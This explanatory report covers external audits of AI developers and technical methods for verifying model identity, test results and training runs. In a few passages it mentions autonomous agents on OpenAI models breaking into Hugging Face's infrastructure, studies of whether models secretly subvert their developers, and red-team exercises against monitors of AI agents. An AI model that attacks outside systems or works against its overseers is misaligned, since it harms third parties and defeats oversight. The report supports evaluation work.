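On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who use and test them; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for matters such as conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

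| Evaluator | Size or duration | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of internal risk teams, with three exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models and training records; approved staff | Two reports; redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
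| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on one training run | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | Findings after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, documents and researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
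| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics objected that this was not the access Altman had promised. According to Boise State Public Radio, Von Arx thinks that only two of the four assessors really seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessor's team.

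Such rules weaken one of the best protections against dishonesty, which is that several employees usually know the truth. A worried employee would probably hesitate to approach an evaluator who has to inform the company. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators. thezvi reports that OpenAI's stated reason involved inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration. All three criticised the new agreements. They may hold a grievance, but they had also seen how OpenAI dealt with evaluators.

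Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, but readers might not know what the employee had alleged.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

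Limited access can be enough to answer a narrow question. Apollo will examine four claims, such as that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and with four months and the relevant training records it may be able to judge them well. But the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They will be little help to a customer who wants to know whether OpenAI's cyber rating for a product is right or whether its safeguards against hackers work. thezvi points out that these assessments also don't cover whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

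METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. The team's access is in some ways broader than AAL-2 requires, but it falls short of AAL-3 because six people cannot examine "any system, process, or decision" and the team has no access to the model architecture. OpenAI's agreements go deeper than AAL-1 on a few subjects but do not cover the whole company.

### Redaction, delay and veto

A developer that controls publication can undo the benefits of good access. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations that preceded the agreements. They said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, even though both had publicly promised editorial independence. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic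 replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Redactions do the least damage if the evaluator marks them and can say whether they were justified. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025, it read the redacted passages and concluded that, on balance, Anthropic's stated reasons justified removing them. Readers could not see the text, but they had an outsider's opinion that Anthropic had not removed it simply because it was embarrassing. This works less well when a trade secret is itself evidence of risk, as details of a company's training methods can be.

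Delays also have a good purpose, because publishing a way past a model's safeguards as soon as an evaluator finds it could help attackers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A fixed period, such as the 90 days common in software security, would provide that time. An open-ended delay could leave customers using a faulty model for months without knowing it.

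A veto is worse than either because the public may never learn that an evaluation took place. Readers would then see only the evaluations that ended well. Transluce's agreement is less severe, since readers know what Transluce cannot report. But the models a developer uses only internally can be its most capable, and outsiders know least about them.

### What happened after the Hugging Face attack

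One investigation shows what can go wrong even without a veto. In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but, according to The Indian Express, spent six days there over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts of what the agents had done and received a more complete set only on the last visit. If the investigation had ended after two days, it would have relied on the incomplete record. Nothing suggests that OpenAI withheld the transcripts on purpose, and the investigators praised the access it eventually gave them. They found the gaps because they had time to study the data and could go back and ask for more.

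OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and wrote that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

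That admission is unusually direct evidence that depending on a developer can affect an evaluator. METR does not take money from AI companies, yet it had to consider whether it or others would lose future access if the report was harsh. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Readers cannot tell how different the report would have been if OpenAI had been legally required to give the investigators access.

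### Who should choose and pay the auditor

In Gujarat, auditors became much more honest after researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked their work. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI solve the payment problem at most, because the developers still choose their evaluators.

METR gets its funding from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donations let METR lose a developer's goodwill without losing its income. However, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* mentions that AI companies had given it computing credits.

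Other evaluators have closer business ties with developers. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to evaluate Anthropic's models, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Faculty meets that test while its parent has so much business with Anthropic. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined.

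Technology companies have paid for unreliable certification before. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that they met its privacy standards, and told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. Visitors to those websites could not tell from the seal whether TRUSTe had repeated the check. An AI developer that displayed an old audit next to a new model would mislead its customers in a similar way.

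Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and an accreditation scheme to exclude unqualified auditors. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. From AAL-3 upwards, somebody other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. Gujarat's reform also used outside payment, combined with rechecking.

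Some critics think private auditors will always have conflicts of interest, as accountants have had, and that only governments should audit AI developers. A government inspector can demand access and does not need to be invited back. But legal power is of little use without expert staff, as New York City's hiring law showed. A government may also have conflicts of interest, for instance if it relies on the developer's models for defence.

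Insurers could also choose the auditor. An insurer that must pay when a model causes harm would lose money by trusting a falsely reassuring report, so it has reason to prefer a strict auditor. This could work for ordinary losses, such as a company's costs after a model leaks its data. It would work less well for catastrophes, because no insurer could fully cover them and past claims would be little help in setting a price. Insurers have also been asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and insist on explicit coverage when they buy from frontier AI companies.

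### Money is easier to find than people

Auditing every major model would be affordable. If five developers each released three major models a year, AAL-1 audits of all 15 would cost between $4.5 million and $9 million at Brundage and colleagues' prices. AAL-2 audits would cost at least $15 million. METR alone raised several times $15 million in half a year.

Finding enough people to do the audits is harder. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal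 documents and to leave some areas unexamined.

Small teams have nevertheless found problems that developers had missed. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. One person from METR and one from Redwood also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises looked for flaws in a defined system. That takes far less work than establishing that no serious problem exists anywhere in a company, so the exercises don't show whether six people can do the larger job.

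Evaluators increasingly use AI to make up for a lack of staff. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analysis often left out key details or was wrong or overconfident. Readers who want to rely on such a report need to know which conclusions a person checked against the original transcripts.

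Secrecy makes the shortage of experts worse. Developers reasonably fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, and evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Measures discussed in the negotiations included having the developer's staff watch evaluators at work and barring people from working inside two developers at once. Supervision by company staff would make confidential interviews impossible, and the ban would shrink an already small pool of experts.

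METR does not share the work of its team embedded at Anthropic with its other staff, including those working with Anthropic on different projects. This compromise protects secrets without limiting which companies METR as a whole can evaluate, but it also means that colleagues who might spot an error cannot see the evidence.

### Rules that require outside evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI can largely set the terms of outside audits because almost nothing obliges them to accept auditors. Trump has called the White House Accord "morally binding". More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, control of their findings and protection from retaliation.

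Illinois will be the first US state to require audits. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An annual audit suits things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions and protects its model weights, but it would be a poor check on individual models, since a developer could release several between audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that change daily.

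Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the chapter on safety agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

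Both exceptions are sensible, since experts are scarce and many new models differ little from older ones. But the developer first judges whether its model is similar enough or a candidate sufficiently qualified, much as employers in New York decide whether the hiring law applies to them. The European Commission can question that judgement if it knows enough about the model to suspect a mistake.

A lawsuit can also bring out evidence a developer would prefer not to share. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, so OpenAI could not limit the state to an approved list of employees as it can with Apollo.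 But the process may take years, and much of the evidence could remain sealed.

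## Technical checks that need less trust

Auditors and courts learn about a model by getting the developer to open its records. Researchers are building checks that need less cooperation, using statistics, secure chips or cryptography. Each verifies a narrow fact, such as which model is answering a customer or whether a test was really run on that model.

### Whether the customer gets the advertised model

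A cloud host that sells access to a model can save money by quietly running a cheaper version. For example, it can store the weights with less precision, which saves memory but may make the answers worse. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how a customer could detect this with a two-sample test, a standard way to judge whether two sets of data come from the same source. The customer collects answers from a trusted copy of the model, sends the host the same prompts, and compares the two sets.

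Models answer partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't prove that the host's version differs from the trusted copy. For example, when asked to "Name a colour", the trusted copy might answer "blue" 60% of the time and "red" 40%, while the host's version answers "blue" 90% of the time and "red" 10%.

- Two answers from the trusted copy match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).
- Two answers from the host match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).
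- One answer from each matches 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1).

The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.52 + 0.82 − 1.16 = 0.18. If both were the same model, the result would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the customer can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate, repeating this a thousand times. If fewer than ten of the random splits give 0.18 or more, the difference is significant at the 1% level. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers had the same piece of text.

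In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77% of the time. It always detected a swap for a different model, except for some swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (the addresses where hosts serve a model) from nine companies offering Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those from Meta's published weights, and some were as far from the original as a different model would be. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A wrongly configured setting could also cause a failure, so a failed test does not show that the host was cheating. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, though according to the paper, the company did not see the research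 before publication.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers, a riskier part of the market, which offer closed models cheaply or in countries where the developer does not sell them. They found 17 such services used across 187 research papers. They checked 24 endpoints from three of the services against "fingerprints", patterns of answers typical of each model. Eleven endpoints failed and three more deviated substantially. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence of which model is answering, not proof, and they do not extend their results to the other 14 services.

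### Honest differences and partial swaps

Honest hosts may add their own instructions to a model or change how random its answers are. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that tests built around a single reference setup mistake such changes for a substituted model. Making a test more tolerant can leave it unable to detect a host that swaps the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that other tests, once they allowed for the same legitimate settings, had no power to detect substitution in 10% of requests from a sample of 200. Its own method scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A change of settings shifts all the scores together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stay surprising whatever the setting.

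Another approach relies on what a model does rather than what it writes. *AgentProv* (2026) records which of several equivalent software tools a model picks, and it detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs it tested. However, *CertClaim* notes that an honest host's instructions may also change these choices.

A dishonest host might also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Test prompts are harder to recognise when they look like ordinary customer requests.

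Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy, so they must use the developer's own service as the reference. This comparison can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that sells a different version from the one it tested. An auditor could detect that only by keeping answers from the tested version for comparison. Even then, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 would be hard to check, because Anthropic openly passes some blocked requests to older models.

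### Tests that the hardware signs

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts the data it is working on, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a statement of which software is running. The statement identifies each file by its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

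Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to link a test result to a particular model:

1. The developer and the auditor each check the chip's signed statement to confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither can see what the other has sent.
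3. The enclave runs the test and signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log.
4. Customers later use the model in another enclave, which checks that the weights have the same hash and signs each answer.

The last step lets the customer confirm that the model now answering is the one that was tested. Otherwise, a developer could have one model tested and sell another.

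Their prototype was small and slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The Amazon enclaves it used had no GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models, so it produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, against $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The paper's summary puts this at 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the processor without the enclave.)

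Newer GPUs have built-in secure modes that remove most of this slowdown. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found a 1–3% loss on the newer B200 after careful tuning, but a 30–40% loss with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid both work for a secure-computing company.

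### Google's double-blind pilot

In 2024 the software nonprofit OpenMined tried a test in an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. Google DeepMind (2026) later announced a test of a commercial closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Double Blind Evals*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, supplied prompts no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI did not see the weights, and Google did not see the prompts or the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts.

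Keeping the prompts secret prevents Google from training later models on them, even by accident. But both sides also want to hide some of their code, and hidden code could be used to extract the other side's secrets. The proposed solution is to restrict hidden code to a list of approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect all of the software.

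Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the statement about the enclave's software, so AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the check. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated the test, but they disclose these weaknesses. They report that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

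Using any enclave also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the cloud company must protect the machines from physical attack. The pilot ended with the test, and Trask and colleagues describe no signed link to the Gemini service that customers use.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, and it does not depend on a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a code that fixes them without disclosing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights give a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a separate proof for each layer of the model, so that many machines can work on the proofs at once.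 Hashes confirm that each layer starts from the output of the one before.

Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), one leading system took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check it. For the version with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) cites 803 seconds per pass through the model.

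If each token needs its own pass, a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 4.6 days to prove. With 100-token answers, it would take 465 days unless the developer divided the work among many machines. The most advanced models are also far larger, with trillions of parameters.

Faster methods prove less. The scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds because the developer reveals only the calculation along a path through the network, so it is more like a spot check than a proof of the full calculation. The verifier also sees the weights on that path.

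Another limit on secrecy is that earlier zero-knowledge systems for AI do not hide a model's architecture, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Anthropic withholds its architecture even from the METR staff who work in its offices, so it would probably object to publishing proofs that disclosed it.

### Checking the record of a training run

California, New York and the EU have rules with thresholds based on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing threshold rule has an independent technical way to confirm the figure a developer reports.

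*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what developers say about their training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they held in memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that every snapshot belonged to a declared run. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Shavit acknowledges unsolved problems with the design, including the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, many of which lack the necessary security features.

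One of those problems was how to check a transcript without repeating the whole run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined three checks:

- **Fixed order:** the hash of the training data determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. A developer who changed even one document would get a completely different order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards.
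- **Fresh memory:** a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on. The verifier tests each saved copy on a sample of the text that supposedly came just before it, and a missing improvement suggests that the copy is fake.
- **Partial reruns:** the verifier repeats short stretches that look suspicious and compares the resulting weights.

The first two checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. After verifying the transcript, the verifier can count the parameters and tokens and calculate the number of operations.

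The main experiment used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens. That training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations by the formula in the AI Diffusion Rule, roughly 15 million times fewer than the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws. The checks can miss a modest amount of extra data hidden in a few parts of the run, and they do not work for reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance. The verifier also has to see the developer's data and weights.

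*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps more of this secret. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every training step, adds it to a signed chain that the trainer cannot later edit, and replays some steps at random. If it replayed 1% of steps, a trainer who faked a single step would probably escape, but one who faked 300 would have a 95% chance of being caught. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the software added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the recording program, even though it runs on the trainer's own machines.

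Researchers have also tried to prove training in zero knowledge. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives times for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it calculates them by adding up the times for individual operations, without proving a complete training run.

### Looking for training nobody declared

A perfect transcript of one training run does not reveal other runs that the developer left out, so researchers have tried to detect training from the chips' physical behaviour.

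Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power and temperature. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling training from other work on nine types of GPU, but only 43–87% accurate on the hardest disguised cases. It wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted jobs, so a regulator checking 10,000 such jobs would get about 300 false alarms. The chip's operator could falsify the readings unless the hardware protected them.

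An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Their classifier identified training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Training was hardest to detect when they disguised it by mixing small updates into ordinary use. The classifier caught this 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights change. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28–69%, which would also discourage cheating.

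*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier first records the chip's supply current during permitted work, and the monitor later flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But an operator who secretly trains during the first recording can make the monitor miss later training. In one case, about 90 seconds of training in a half-hour recording was enough for it to miss a disguised run completely.

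Both studies used a single GPU, while frontier developers train on many thousands. The probes also detect training without measuring how many operations it uses, although an inspector who knows the hardware can calculate an upper limit. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform at most 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is below the American threshold. That limit holds only if the developer used no other chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a developer that spreads a run across many sites, each too small to report.

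*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that each future chip attach a receipt to its results, stating how much computing went into them, so that a verifier can add up the receipts behind a finished model. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a developer might still present parts of one large run as several unrelated ones unless the receipts also covered data passed from one run to the next.

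### Where a model came from

A buyer may also want to know whether a model is a modified version of an earlier one, as K2 Think is of Alibaba's Qwen. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends both models the same prompts and measures how often their outputs agree. Any two competent models will agree on many prompts, so the test compares this rate with the rate for models known to be unrelated. If the suspect pair agrees significantly more often, one model probably derives from the other.

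In a trial on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the pairs the test flagged really were related, and the test found 80–90% of the derived models. The 90–95% figure depends on how common derived models are. Suppose a test finds 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated ones. If half of 1,000 models were derived, 94% of its flags would be correct. If only 100 were derived, it would flag 85 of them along with 45 unrelated models, and only 65% of its flags would be correct. A flag from one such test should therefore lead to a request for training records rather than a penalty.

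A developer that wants to hide a model's origins may be harder to catch. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent test, assumes the provider may know the general method but not the particular prompts. It also needs detailed output from the original model, including the probability of each possible next token, which the developer of a closed model may not supply.

### Matching the checks to the claims

| Statement | What a technical check can show | What it leaves open |
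|---|---|---|
| Identity | A host's answers match a reference, or the weights have the same hash as those tested | Whether the reference is right; whether the safeguards and settings are the same |
| Capability | A particular model got a particular score on a particular test | Whether the test was hard enough and brought out the model's full ability |
| Safeguards | The protections stopped a stated share of test attacks, if the enclave ran them with the model | Whether new attacks would succeed |
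| Legal category | For small models so far, the data and computing in a declared run; with some errors, whether one model derives from another | Undeclared runs; what the law means |

None of these methods can prove that a model's risk is low, because that depends on what attackers will try, how much harm would follow and how much harm is acceptable. In the earlier example of an audited cyber claim, signed logs could have revealed the software crashes that caused the low score, but not whether 50% was the right warning level.
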